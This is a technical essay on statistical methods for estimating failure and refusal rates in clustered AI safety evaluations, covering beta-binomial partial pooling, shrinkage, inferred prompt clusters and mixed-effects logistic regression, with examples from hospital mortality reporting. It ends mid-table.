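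Empirical Bayes estimates a and b from the data instead of choosing them in advance. The simplest version, the method of moments, matches the model's mean and correlation to the observed ones. Here the mean, a/(a + b), must be 0.1 and the correlation, 1/(a + b + 1), must be 1/6, so a + b = 5, a = 0.5 and b = 4.5. With these values, the expected counts are 13.6 topics with no failures, 4.0 with one, 1.6 with two and 0.8 with three or more. The observed counts are 14, 3, 2 and 1.

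| Failures in five responses | Topics | Observed rate | Partial pooling | Uniform prior on each topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 0% | 5% | 14% |
| 1 | 3 | 20% | 15% | 29% |
| 2 | 2 | 40% | 25% | 43% |
| 3 | 1 | 60% | 35% | 57% |
| Average over topics | 20 | 10% | 10% | 21% |

The last column shows a common alternative, analysing each topic separately with a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). Although this prior treats every failure rate as equally likely, it has the effect of adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary non-failure to every topic. Across 20 topics, this adds 20 imaginary failures to the 10 real ones and raises the overall failure rate from 10% to (10 + 20)/(100 + 40), or 21%. If the beta-binomial model is right, the typical error of these estimates is 14.8 percentage points, which is worse than using the raw rates.

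Partial pooling also gives narrower intervals. For the worst topic, the middle 95% of the distribution runs from 10% to 65%, while the exact interval from its five responses alone runs from 15% to 95%. For a topic without failures, the upper limit falls from 52% to 24%.

These intervals are too narrow because they treat a and b as known, and 20 topics provide little information about a + b. Moving one failure from the worst topic to one with no failures would have raised the estimate of a + b from 5 to 17. The actual counts are only about twice as probable if a + b is 5 as if it is 17, yet using 17 would lower the estimate for the worst topic from 35% to 21%. If the ten failures had fallen in ten different topics, the estimated correlation would have been negative. An analyst would then have to set it to zero and estimate a 10% failure rate for every topic.

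A fully Bayesian analysis allows for this uncertainty by giving the mean and a + b their own prior distributions, as Bowyer and colleagues did in their simulations. These priors also affect the answer. The ones they used favour small values of a + b, with a median of about 0.7. At that value, a topic's own five responses would get 88% of the weight, so its estimate would shrink little towards the mean.

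### What shrinkage assumes, and whom it hurts

Partial pooling assumes that the clusters are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results, the analyst has no reason to expect one cluster to fail more often than another. Their actual failure rates may still differ. But if the analyst already knows that the model is overcautious about medicines, the clusters about medicines aren't exchangeable with the rest.

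Shrinkage reduces the total error, but it doesn't help every cluster. In the running example, it improves the estimate, on average, for topics with true failure rates between about 1.3% and 49%. If the AI never fails on a topic, the estimate is always 5%, which is a small error, but the raw rate would have been exactly right. A topic with a true rate of 60% gets an average estimate of 35%, and its typical error rises from 22 to 27 points. Such topics are rare under the fitted model, but safety evaluations are meant to find them.

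Charles Stein showed in 1956 that, under certain conditions, a shrinkage estimator for three or more averages estimated at once can have a lower total expected error than the raw averages, whatever the true values are. Partly because of this famous result, some analysts believe that shrinkage is always safe. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (George, Ročková and colleagues, 2015) calls this safety an illusion, because Stein's result covers a very special situation. Outside that situation, shrinking towards the wrong target can do serious harm.

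### The dispute over small hospitals

Their example was Hospital Compare, a website where Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, published each hospital's death rate within 30 days of a heart attack. Its model adjusted for patients' age and illnesses, and treated each hospital's remaining effect on the log-odds of death as a draw from one normal distribution. Hospitals with few patients therefore got estimates close to those of an average hospital. The problem was hard to see because no small hospital had enough patients to show that its estimate was wrong.

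*The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship* (Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2010) checked the Hospital Compare model against data on 208,157 patients at 3,629 hospitals. Earlier research had found that hospitals treating few heart attacks tend to have higher death rates, even after adjusting for how ill their patients are, but the model assumed no such relationship. The paper found that the model significantly underestimated deaths at small hospitals, and that adding each hospital's number of patients improved its predictions.

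George and colleagues repeated the check with later records. They fitted the models to two years of data and predicted deaths in the following six months. They then matched each of 1,302 patients at the 747 hospitals with the fewest heart attacks to five similar patients at the busiest hospitals.

| | Hospitals with the fewest patients | Matched patients at the busiest hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Actual death rate | 28.3% | 19.8% |
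| Predicted, shrinking all hospitals to one average | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Predicted, with the target depending on patient numbers | 28.4% | 20.7% |

The original model reduced a gap of 8.5 points to 1.5. The matched comparison can't prove that small hospitals cause the extra deaths, since their patients might have been sicker in ways the records don't show. But the model used the same records, so its predictions should at least have matched the totals in them.

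Medicare had already asked a committee of statisticians about this complaint. Ash, Fienberg and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance*, defended shrinkage. They argued that raw rates at small hospitals vary mostly by chance, so large reductions in the reported differences are appropriate when the true differences are small. But they made it a top priority to investigate targets that depend on each hospital's characteristics. I think the case for shrinkage is sound, but the single national target was a mistake.

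The same correction works for prompt clusters. Suppose that eight of the 20 topics concern medicines and that nine of the ten failures are in those eight. The partial-pooling estimates add up to 6.5 expected failures for the medical topics and 3.5 for the other twelve, but the actual numbers were 9 and 1. This is a smaller version of the hospital error, and using a separate average as the target for each group (22.5% for medical topics and 1.7% for the others) corrects it. If a + b stayed at 5, a medical topic without failures would then get an estimate of 11%, and a non-medical one less than 1%.

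Evaluators should choose such groupings before they see the results, because one can always find some feature that the failing topics share. They should also be careful about using cluster size as a predictor. Ash and colleagues warned that a hospital's patient numbers can be a result of its quality as well as a cause, and they preferred other characteristics or patient numbers from earlier years. Cluster size can likewise be a result of the failure rate if an evaluator writes more prompts on a topic after seeing the AI fail on it.

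### The shape of the distribution

Even with a good target, estimates can be poor if the beta distribution has the wrong shape. AI systems may fail rarely on most topics and very often on a few. *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (2025) found a related pattern when groups of language models judged the same items. The number of correct judgments per item peaked at both ends of the range, where nearly all the models were right or nearly all were wrong. A plain binomial model predicted a single peak, and the paper replaced it with a mixture of beta-binomial distributions.

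The running example can't rule out a mixture either. Suppose that 85% of topics fail 3% of the time and 15% fail half the time. The observed counts are about two-thirds as probable under this model as under the fitted beta-binomial, so the data hardly favour one over the other. But the estimates change a lot:

| Failures in five responses | Beta distribution | Two kinds of topic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3% |
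| 1 | 15% | 11% |
| 2 | 25% | 44% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |

The mixture model pulls the estimate for a topic with two failures up towards the bad group's failure rate. An evaluator who suspects that failures are all-or-nothing should fit both models and report both sets of estimates.

### Finding bad clusters without being fooled by noise

Shrinkage can reduce false alarms but cause more real problems to be missed. A study summarised in the trade magazine OR Manager (2016) compared how well models with and without shrinkage identify low-quality hospitals. Among hospitals with few cases, models with shrinkage missed 90.6% of the low-quality ones, and models without it missed 65.3%. However, 38.9% of the hospitals that the models without shrinkage labelled low-quality were really average, compared with 5.3% for the models with shrinkage. According to the study, shrinkage may be better if wrongly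 labelling an average hospital is the worse mistake.

That reasoning seems sensible for a hospital that could lose money or patients, but it applies poorly to AI evaluation. Wrongly suspecting a topic means evaluating a few dozen more responses, while missing a topic with a high failure rate may mean releasing a model with a serious fault. I would still use shrinkage to estimate the rates, but treat a moderate suspicion as enough reason to investigate.

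The beta-binomial model also gives the probability that a topic's true failure rate exceeds a chosen limit. With a limit of 20%, this probability is 4% for a topic with no failures, 27% for one failure, 60% for two and 84% for three. Flagging every topic with a probability above 25% would pick out all six topics with failures, while a threshold of 80% would pick out only the one with three failures. The evaluator should set both the limit and the threshold in advance, based on how serious each kind of mistake would be.

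We can also use these probabilities to estimate how many topics are bad. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) computes each prompt's probability of exceeding a limit, then derives the distribution of the number of prompts that do. It gives each prompt an independent beta prior, so the prompts don't share information. Applying the same calculation to the partially pooled topics gives an expected 3.4 topics above 20% and a 0.5% chance that there are none, so the evaluator can be almost certain that some topic is bad without knowing which. Uniform priors would raise the expected number to 8.4, mostly because they give each of the 14 empty topics a 26% chance of exceeding the limit.

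Counting bad topics from the shrunken estimates is a mistake, because the estimates are less spread out than the true rates. Here their standard deviation is 8.7 points, compared with 12.2 for the true rates, as estimated by the statistical model. A chart of the shrunken estimates would make the AI model being tested look more consistent than it is.

Reports should print the raw counts next to the estimates. A reader who sees "3 of 5, estimated at 35%" knows how little data the topic had and how far the statistical model moved the estimate from the raw rate of 60%. Without the counts, the same 35% could come from 35 failures in 100 responses.

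The best way to check a suspicious topic is to collect more data on it. If the evaluator writes 20 new prompts on the worst topic, that topic's own responses get 25/30 of the weight in its estimate instead of half. The estimate rises to 52% if 12 of the new prompts fail and drops to 18% if two fail. The prompts must be new, because repeating the original five would mostly show whether those particular prompts are bad. Retesting only the topics with failures could also miss other bad topics, since the expected number of the 14 topics with no failures that have a true rate above 20% is about 0.6 under the model.

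### Inferring clusters from the wording

The methods so far require someone to define the clusters, but many benchmarks are plain lists of prompts. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, propose to infer the clusters from the prompts themselves. Their method has five steps:

1. A small language model turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
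2. The computer draws a number of clusters from a prior distribution centred on about half the number of prompts.
3. It merges the most similar prompts, then the most similar groups, until that number of clusters remains.
4. It assumes that all prompts in a cluster share one rate with a uniform prior. It draws each cluster's rate from the resulting beta distribution and averages the rates, with every cluster counting equally.
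5. It weights this average by how probable the observed results are under that grouping, after averaging over all possible rates.

The computer repeats steps 2 to 5 many times, then calculates the estimate and its interval from the weighted results. Drawing from a convenient distribution and then correcting with weights is called importance sampling.

Llewellyn and colleagues tested the method on four sets of 36 to 64 prompts each from Garak, a program that scans language models for vulnerabilities. They collected 25 responses per prompt from each of two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, and recorded whether each attack succeeded. Their method's average error in predicting held-out results was 4% to 73% lower than that of methods that ignore clusters. Judging by the inferred clusters, treating every prompt as independent overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of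 1.3 to 5.6.

These results are encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Llewellyn and colleagues used human cluster labels to split each cluster between the training and held-out data, so a held-out prompt usually had similar prompts in the training data. The test therefore shows that similar prompts have similar rates, but not how well the method predicts a new kind of prompt or whether its intervals contain the true overall rate as often as they should.

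The choice of clusters can also change which model looks safer. On attacks that try to make a model print control codes for a computer terminal, the simple success rates were 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia. The estimates were 26% and 24% with the inferred clusters, but 20% and 23% with human-drawn clusters, which made Mamba look safer than Pythia.

### Where the method's assumptions fail

The assumption of one shared rate per cluster is doubtful for refusals, which can depend on a prompt's exact wording. Suppose a cluster has two prompts, each tried 25 times, and one always fails while the other never does. The method would treat these as 50 independent attempts with the same failure rate and give an interval of about 37% to 63%. But we can infer very little from two such prompts about how often a third would fail.

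The fifth step offers some protection, since it gives very little weight to groupings that merge such different prompts. But the method always merges the most similar prompts first, so it can separate the two closest prompts in the benchmark only by giving every prompt its own cluster. Llewellyn and colleagues suggest letting rates vary within a cluster as a future extension, and I think evaluations of refusals would need it.

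Giving every cluster equal weight prevents a benchmark's author from moving the result by adding 50 near-copies of one prompt, but it also makes a single odd prompt in its own cluster count as much as a large group. Equal weighting nearly doubled the reported rate for clusters A and B earlier, and here the embedding model and the merging rule determine which prompts get the extra weight.

The uniform prior pulls estimates upward here, as in the running example. On attacks that try to make a model write JavaScript code using software packages that don't exist, the simple success rate was 4% for both models. For comparison, Llewellyn and colleagues also gave every prompt its own cluster, which raised the estimate to 7%. At a rate of 4%, 25 responses contain one success on average, so the formula gives (1 + 1)/(25 + 2), or 7.4%. Their full method gave 5%, because each cluster combines several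 prompts and the imaginary success counts for less. With only one response per prompt and no merging, the same prior would turn 4% into 35%.

The prior on the number of clusters is also narrower than Llewellyn and colleagues suggest when they call it relatively diffuse, though they report that other diffuse priors gave similar results. For 36 prompts, the size of their smallest set, it has a mean of 19 clusters and a standard deviation of only about 4. An overcount of 5.6 would mean about six clusters in that set. The prior gives six or fewer clusters a probability of about 0.03%, so only about three of their 10,000 draws would fall in that range. In the larger sets, an overcount of that size would be even less likely under the prior. Some of the estimates may therefore depend on only a few draws, which could be why several of the reported intervals have almost no width.

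An evaluator with an unlabelled benchmark can use embeddings to draft clusters and then correct them by hand, without looking at the results. Embeddings can miss groups that matter, since prompts on unrelated subjects may fail for the same reason, such as a shared template or an alarming word. After settling the clusters, the evaluator should replace the uniform prior with a Beta(a, b) distribution estimated from all of them, so that low failure rates aren't pulled towards 50%. Repeating the analysis with coarser and finer clusters shows how much the conclusions depend on the grouping.

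## What does mixed-effects logistic regression estimate?

Mixed-effects logistic regression estimates the log-odds of failure in a typical cluster, how much the log-odds vary between clusters, and how much features such as a prompt's language or the AI model's version shift them. An analyst has to calculate the average failure rate over clusters from these estimates. When failures are rare, that average can be several times the rate in a typical cluster.

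### One intercept per cluster

If cluster j has failure rate p_j, the simplest version of the regression is

log(p_j / (1 − p_j)) = β₀ + u_j, with u_j drawn from Normal(0, σ²).

The left side is the cluster's log-odds of failure. The intercept β₀ is the same for every cluster. The random intercept u_j is cluster j's shift from β₀, and the regression treats these shifts as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Given u_j, responses within cluster j fail independently with probability p_j. The regression is called "mixed" because it combines fixed effects, such as β₀, with random effects, such as u_j.

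If β₀ = −3 and σ = 1.5, a cluster with u_j = 0 fails 4.7% of the time. A cluster one standard deviation higher has log-odds of −1.5 and fails 18% of the time, and one a standard deviation lower fails 1.1% of the time.

These round numbers describe the running example about as well as the beta-binomial model did:

| Failures in five responses | Topics observed | Expected, beta-binomial | Expected, logistic | Estimated rate, beta-binomial | Estimated rate, logistic |
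|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 13.6 | 13.8 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 3 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 15% | 13% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 (expected counts: 3 or more) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 35% | 38% |

If the model only needs to account for one set of clusters, mixed-effects logistic regression has no real advantage over the beta-binomial, which has easier arithmetic. Regression is useful because it can include much more than that.

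### Adding prompts, predictors and AI models

Suppose the evaluator tests an old and a new version of an AI model, in English and Swahili, with several responses to each prompt. For prompt i in cluster j, the regression becomes

log-odds of failure = β₀ + β₁ × new + β₂ × Swahili + u_j + v_ij.

The variable "new" is 1 for the new version and 0 for the old one, and "Swahili" is coded the same way. β₁ is the change in log-odds when the new version answers the same prompt, and e^β₁ is the corresponding odds ratio. The term v_ij is the prompt's own shift, with standard deviation σ_v, and σ_u is now the standard deviation between clusters. The beta-binomial model as used earlier has no predictors and only one level of grouping. An evaluator who suspected that medical topics had a different failure rate had to give them a separate average by hand, but here "medical" can be added as another predictor.

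Prompts are nested in clusters if each prompt belongs to only one cluster. Two groupings are crossed if members of one can be combined with many members of the other, as when every AI model answers every prompt. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual performance, uses both kinds of grouping. Its regression gives a random intercept to each test item, each language and each family of AI models. Items are nested in languages and AI models in families, but languages and families are crossed. Each family also has its own random slope for model size, so accuracy can rise faster with size in some families than in others.

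Evaluators may also see this regression called item response theory. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) points out that the Rasch model from educational testing is a mixed-effects logistic regression with a random intercept for each test-taker and each question.

A comparison between AI models usually needs one more term, a random intercept for each combination of cluster and AI model. Without it, the equation above assumes that the update multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor in every cluster, but an update might fix one topic and break another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) included such terms in its analysis of 29,923 results on 1,117 tasks, nested in nine benchmarks. The results came from 54 AI models and 13 scaffolds, the software that lets a model act as an agent. The paper notes that these terms can change the models' rankings even when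 their average effects stay the same.

Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) left this term out in *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*. They ran three AI models three times each on 441 bug reports and recorded whether each attempt fixed the bug. Their pooled regression has a random intercept for each report and includes the AI model as a predictor. They estimated that MiniMax M2.5's odds of success were 1.55 times those of Gemini 3 Flash (95% interval 1.23 to 1.97). But the regression treats an AI model's three attempts at the same report as independent, given the report's difficulty. If different bugs are hard for different AI models, that interval is too narrow.

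A predictor's coefficient can also be biased when the predictor is related to the random intercepts. For example, if prompts with alarming words are more common in topics that fail more often for other reasons, the regression may attribute some of those failures to the words. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015), in *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model*, recommend adding the cluster's average of the predictor (here, the share of a topic's prompts that contain alarming words) alongside the predictor itself. The predictor's coefficient then compares prompts with and without alarming words within the same topic.

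### Why the intercept is not the average failure rate

With β₀ = −3 and σ = 1.5, the median cluster fails 4.7% of the time, but the average over clusters is 9.7%. The two differ because the random intercepts are symmetric on the log-odds scale but not after conversion to percentages. A cluster one standard deviation above the median has a failure rate 13.5 percentage points higher, while one the same distance below has a rate only 3.6 points lower.

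To get the average, the analyst converts every possible random intercept to a failure rate and weights each rate by how common that intercept is:

average rate = ∫ 1/(1 + e^−(β₀ + u)) × f(u) du,

where f(u) is the density of the normal distribution with standard deviation σ. This integral has no simple solution, but a computer can evaluate it in an instant. There is also a good approximation, which divides the intercept by a factor that grows with σ before converting it to a percentage:

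average log-odds ≈ β₀ / √(1 + 0.346σ²).

In the example, this gives −3/1.33, or −2.25, which corresponds to a failure rate of 9.5%. The table keeps the intercept at −3 and changes only the spread:

| σ | Median cluster | Average, by the integral | Average, by the approximation | Middle 95% of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | all at 4.7% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 6.9% | 7.0% | 0.7% to 26% |
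| 1.5 | 4.7% | 9.7% | 9.5% | 0.3% to 48% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 19.4% | 18.6% | 0.01% to 95% |

When prompts are nested in clusters, σ² in the approximation is the sum of the prompt-level and cluster-level variances. *Can the buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?* (Bottomley, Kirby and colleagues, 2016) shows this for households within villages.

People often confuse the two rates. Pavlou and colleagues simulated medical studies with 1,000 patients in 20 centres and used the fitted regressions to predict risks for patients in new centres. When the correlation within centres was 0.3 on the hidden-score scale, setting the random intercepts to zero made the average predicted risk too low. The predictions were also too spread out, with a calibration slope of 0.79, where 1 is ideal. With the same regressions, integrating over the random intercepts gave a slope of 0.98, and the approximation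 gave 0.96.

Averaging over clusters shrinks the coefficients on predictors in a similar way. In the example, if an update doubles the odds of failure in every cluster, the odds calculated from the average rates rise by a factor of only 1.73. The factor of 2 is the change in odds within each cluster, and 1.73 is the change in the overall odds. Both are correct, but a report should state which one it gives.

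### Rates for known clusters, new clusters and comparisons

To estimate the failure rate of a cluster in the study, the analyst combines β₀ with information about u_j from the cluster's own responses, which shrinks the estimate towards the typical cluster. A quick method inserts the most probable value of u_j into the equation. A better one averages the failure rate over all plausible values. Pavlou and colleagues found that the two methods performed very similarly in simulations with about 50 patients per centre, but the difference matters with five responses per cluster and rare failures. For a topic without failures in the running example, the quick method gives 3.3% and averaging gives 5.0%.

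For a cluster outside the study, the best single prediction is the average rate from the integral, which is 9.7% in the example. This average predicts the rate for any one new topic poorly, since about 14% of new topics would have failure rates above 20%. An evaluator who wants to warn that a new topic could have a high failure rate should also report the share of topics above 20%.

To compare two versions in percentage points, the analyst predicts each prompt's failure rate with "new" set to 0 and again with it set to 1, keeping each cluster's and prompt's random intercept the same. The difference between the two average predictions is the estimated change on the tested prompts. For new clusters, the analyst computes the integral at both settings and takes the difference. If the update doubles the odds of failure, the average rate rises from 9.7% to 15.6%, or by 6.0 points. The rate in the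 median cluster rises from 4.7% to 9.1%, so reporting that rise as the overall effect would understate it by more than a quarter.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports both averaged predictions and predictions for a "typical model". It used a related regression for outcomes between 0 and 1 to study the risk estimates that AI models give. To compare reasoning settings, it set every observation from 168 AI models to each setting in turn, kept the models' random intercepts and averaged the predictions. To graph the predictions for a "typical model", it set the random intercepts to zero.

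### Which variances the data can reveal

As the running example showed, with one response per prompt we can't tell whether a failure came from a bad prompt or from chance. This is because the mean of a single yes-or-no outcome determines its variance, p(1 − p), so the data contain no extra variance for another term to explain (Skrondal and Rabe-Hesketh, 2007, *Redundant Overdispersion Parameters in Multilevel Models for Categorical Responses*).

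Two very different descriptions of the running example therefore fit almost equally well. In one, all prompts on a topic have the same failure rate. In the other, prompts on the same topic differ a lot:

| | Prompts alike within topics | Prompts differ within topics |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −3 | −4.63 |
| Standard deviation between topics | 1.5 | 2.32 |
| Standard deviation between prompts | 0 | 2 |
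| Failure rate of a typical prompt on a typical topic | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| Average failure rate | 9.7% | 9.6% |
| Chance that two prompts on one topic both fail | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Chance that a prompt fails again after failing once | 26% | 50% |

Only the last row would let the evaluator choose between them, and it requires a second response to the same prompt. The average failure rate doesn't depend on what the analyst assumed about prompts, but the typical prompt's rate and the standard deviation between topics do. An analyst with one response per prompt should leave out v_ij and shouldn't compare the resulting σ with one from a study that repeated its prompts.

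Using several AI models helps with part of this problem. If 20 of them answer each prompt once and most fail on the same prompts, the regression can estimate how much prompts differ for AI models in general. It still can't show whether a particular AI model would fail consistently on a prompt that the others pass.

Running each AI model repeatedly also gives more information about how difficult each question is. In the documentation for vitals, an R package for evaluating language models, tidyverse gives an example in which three AI models answer 25 questions three times each, and fits a random intercept for each question. All nine responses to the hardest question were wrong, and a single wrong answer would have been much weaker evidence of its difficulty.

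The distinction matters because inconsistent responses and bad prompts need different fixes. NIST gives an example from two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. A group of AI models scored about 83% on average on each set, so both sets have a failure rate of about 17%. The models' results were more consistent across attempts at the same table question than at the same logic question, but they varied more between table questions. Failures on the tables are therefore more concentrated in particular questions, which a developer could look for and fix.

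### What NIST's regression gained

NIST's example comes from NIST AI 800-3, a February 2026 publication that makes the most prominent recent case for using these regressions in AI evaluation. In it, Keller and colleagues tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual knowledge). They fitted generalized linear mixed models, the family that includes mixed-effects logistic regression. Each question's random effect represents its difficulty, and the fit also measures each AI model's underlying capability.

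On GPQA-Diamond, three methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, the expected score on similar questions outside the benchmark, but their intervals differed in width. The simplest method, which used the average score over questions and its ordinary standard error, gave the widest intervals. A regression-free method that used several attempts per question gave narrower ones, and mixed-effects logistic regression gave the narrowest. For benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the listed questions, the simplest method's intervals were much wider than necessary, and the regression-free method corrected this.

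Most evaluators could improve their intervals just by repeating questions and using the right formula. The further gain from mixed-effects regression depends on its assumptions, which are typically that question effects follow a normal distribution, that predictors act additively on the log-odds, and that responses are independent once the random effects are known. NIST says the gain holds when the regression is "well specified". It adds that the regression offers some ways to check its assumptions, and that these checks can also expose faults in a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, for instance, question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the questions' difficulty for the AI models.

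NIST's results are good evidence for capability benchmarks, where AI models get plenty of questions both right and wrong, but weaker evidence for a safety test with ten failures. In such a test, the estimated average depends heavily on the few clusters in the upper tail of the distribution, where the normal assumption is hardest to check against the data.

### How large σ can be, and what happens to the normal distribution

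Bruno and colleagues fitted eight regressions to their results on software repair. The standard deviation between bug reports ranged from 2.42 to 5.48, after adjusting for the length of the report, the size of the correct fix and other features. If an AI agent fixes one bug half the time, it would fix a bug that is one standard deviation easier 92% of the time if the standard deviation is 2.42, and 99.6% of the time if it is 5.48.

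If the typical bug had a 50% success rate, a standard deviation of 5.48 would leave only 31% of bugs with rates between 10% and 90%. The agent would fix each of the others either almost always or almost never. With three attempts per AI model, a bug that the agent fixes 95% of the time usually looks the same as one that it fixes 99.99% of the time. The data therefore provide little information about how far the intercepts extend at either end, so the model's estimates there depend mostly on the assumption that the intercepts are normally distributed. Bruno and colleagues checked for several other problems, including overdispersion and strongly overlapping predictors, but the diagnostics they describe do not test the distribution's shape.

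Kanke's refusal data for GPT-5.5, with mixed responses on only 7.5% of prompts, are more extreme. A normal distribution centred near 50% would need a standard deviation of about 22 to produce so few mixed results. An increase of one standard deviation would then multiply the odds of refusal by more than three billion. A standard deviation this large results from fitting a single bell curve to two groups of prompts, those that GPT-5.5 refuses and those that it answers, so it shouldn't be interpreted as a measure of how much prompts differ.

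How much it matters if a model assumes the wrong shape for the random-effects distribution depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution: Why Getting It Wrong May Not Matter* (2012) considers each target of an analysis separately. It treats other errors as potentially more serious, such as assuming that the random intercepts are unrelated to a predictor when they aren't.

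The running example shows why it matters which quantity is being estimated. The earlier mixture of two kinds of topic has an average failure rate of about 10%, close to the 9.7% here. But its median topic fails 3% of the time instead of 4.7%, and its estimates for topics with two or three failures are higher. The pooled failures limit the error in the average, but not in the estimates for individual topics.

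Other distributions are possible. Tidyverse suggests a t distribution, which has heavier tails, if a few questions may be unusually easy or hard, and a skewed distribution if most are easy and a few are very hard. A skewed distribution seems a natural choice for safety tests, although data from 20 topics with ten failures could hardly show that it was right.

### Should an evaluator model clusters or averages?

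The alternative is a population-averaged method, such as estimating equations with cluster-robust standard errors, which relates predictors directly to the average failure rate. It needs no assumption about the distribution of random intercepts. Heagerty and Zeger (2000), in *Marginalized Multilevel Models and Likelihood Inference*, also stress that two analysts who disagree about how responses are correlated still estimate the same quantity. In a mixed-effects regression, however, the meaning of β₁ depends on the random intercepts that the analyst holds fixed.

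Their main warning is about a spread that changes with a predictor. Suppose an update leaves the median topic at 4.7% but raises σ from 1.5 to 3, because the AI model becomes much worse on some topics and better on others. The average failure rate doubles from 9.7% to 19.4%. A regression with a single σ for both versions can only fit that rise through β₁, so it would show higher odds of failure in every topic. A population-averaged method would correctly show that the average doubled, but not why. Heagerty and Zeger found that a similar change in spread greatly influenced the estimated effect of a toxic substance on the survival of newborn rats.

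With nested clusters, population-averaged methods can base their standard errors on the top-level clusters, provided there are enough of them. Bottomley and colleagues tested this in simulations based on malaria data from 209 households in six villages, where both malaria and bed net use varied strongly between villages. Nominal 95% intervals for the effect of bed nets had 68% coverage when the standard errors allowed only for clustering within households, and still only 85% when they allowed for clustering within villages.

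Mixed-effects regression is most useful when the evaluator needs to know about particular clusters, such as topics. It estimates each topic's failure rate, separates variation between topics from variation between prompts, and predicts how much new topics will vary. It can also handle uneven data collection better than the pooled failure rate. If an evaluator collects 50 more responses on each topic that shows a failure, the pooled rate will be too high because topics with high failure rates will supply most of the responses. A correctly specified regression that includes all the responses can account for this, because its data include the early results that determined which topics were tested more.

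With complete and balanced data, the choice between mixed-effects regression and simple averages may make little difference. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked Claude 2 to make 70 types of yes-or-no decision about fictional people of different ages, races and genders. They fitted a mixed-effects regression with random effects for the types of decision, and its estimates and error bars were very similar to those from simple differences in average log-odds. Unusually, though, they could read Claude 2's probability of answering "yes" directly. An evaluator who sees only ten refusals in 100 responses can't calculate log-odds for the 14 topics with no refusals.

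A population-averaged estimate is the better default for an overall failure rate, or for its change after an update, if the test has enough clusters. Estimating the rates of individual topics requires partial pooling, and mixed-effects logistic regression is the natural choice once there are predictors or several levels of grouping. An evaluator who fits the regression should also calculate its average failure rate for the tested prompts and compare it with the raw failure rate. In the running example, the regression's average is 9.7% and the raw rate is 10%. A large gap in a balanced test would suggest that the assumed distribution is wrong, though close agreement wouldn't prove that it is right.

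## How is a mixed-effects logistic regression fitted?

Software fits the regression by searching for the β₀ and σ that make the observed failures most probable. The clusters' random intercepts are unobserved, so the software has to average over every value they could take. This average is an integral with no exact formula, and the fitting methods differ mainly in how they approximate it. For a test with one set of clusters, adaptive quadrature is accurate and takes very little computation. Crossed groupings usually require the Laplace approximation or Markov chain Monte Carlo. Penalized quasi-likelihood, the oldest shortcut, does worst on small clusters with rare failures, which makes it a poor choice for AI evaluations.

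### The integral for one cluster

Take a cluster with y failures in n responses. If its random intercept u were known, its failure rate would be p(u) = 1/(1 + e^−(β₀ + u)), and a particular sequence of outcomes would have probability p(u)^y × (1 − p(u))^(n−y). Since u is unknown, the cluster's likelihood is the average of this probability over the normal distribution of u:

L(y) = ∫ p(u)^y × (1 − p(u))^(n−y) × f(u) du.

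The integral of a normal density multiplied by powers of the logistic function has no known exact formula, unlike the similar integral in the beta-binomial model.

Clusters are independent, so the likelihood of the whole data set is the product of their integrals. In the running example, clusters with the same count share an integral, and the computer maximizes

14 log L(0) + 3 log L(1) + 2 log L(2) + log L(3).

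The fitting algorithm tries one pair of values for β₀ and σ, evaluates the four integrals, moves to a pair with a higher likelihood, and stops when it can't find one. With accurate integrals, the likelihood is highest at β₀ = −2.99 and σ = 1.54, close to the round values of −3 and 1.5 used so far.

### Penalized quasi-likelihood

This method avoids the integral by turning the problem into a linear regression with normal errors, where the average over u does have a formula. It repeats four steps:

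1. Start from a guess at each response's log-odds of failure, η, and the matching probability p.
2. Replace each outcome y (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) with a working response, η + (y − p)/(p(1 − p)).
3. Treat the working responses as normally distributed with variance 1/(p(1 − p)), and fit a linear mixed model to them.
4. Use the new estimates of β₀, σ and the random intercepts to update η, and return to step 2 until the estimates settle.

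Step 3 is the weak point. At a failure rate of 4.7%, the working response is 18.1 for a failure and −4.05 for a non-failure, and a normal distribution describes such data badly. Averages over a large cluster with many failures are closer to normal, but averages over five responses aren't.

Rodríguez and Goldman (1995), in *An Assessment of Estimation Procedures for Multilevel Models with Binary Responses*, showed that this can cause large errors. They simulated data with the structure of a survey of health care use in Guatemala and fitted multilevel models to them using two software packages of the time. Both packages greatly underestimated the coefficients and the variation between groups, and their coefficient estimates were no better than those from an ordinary logistic regression that ignored the groups.

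Those packages used a cruder variant, marginal quasi-likelihood, which computes η in step 2 with every random intercept set to zero. *Improved approximations for multilevel models with binary responses* (Goldstein and Rasbash, 1996) compared it with the penalized version on 200 data sets from the same design. Each data set had 2,449 responses in 1,558 small groups, which belonged to 161 larger ones. Goldstein and Rasbash also tried a second-order version, which adds a curvature term to the straight-line approximation.

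| | True value | Marginal | Penalized | Penalized, second order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
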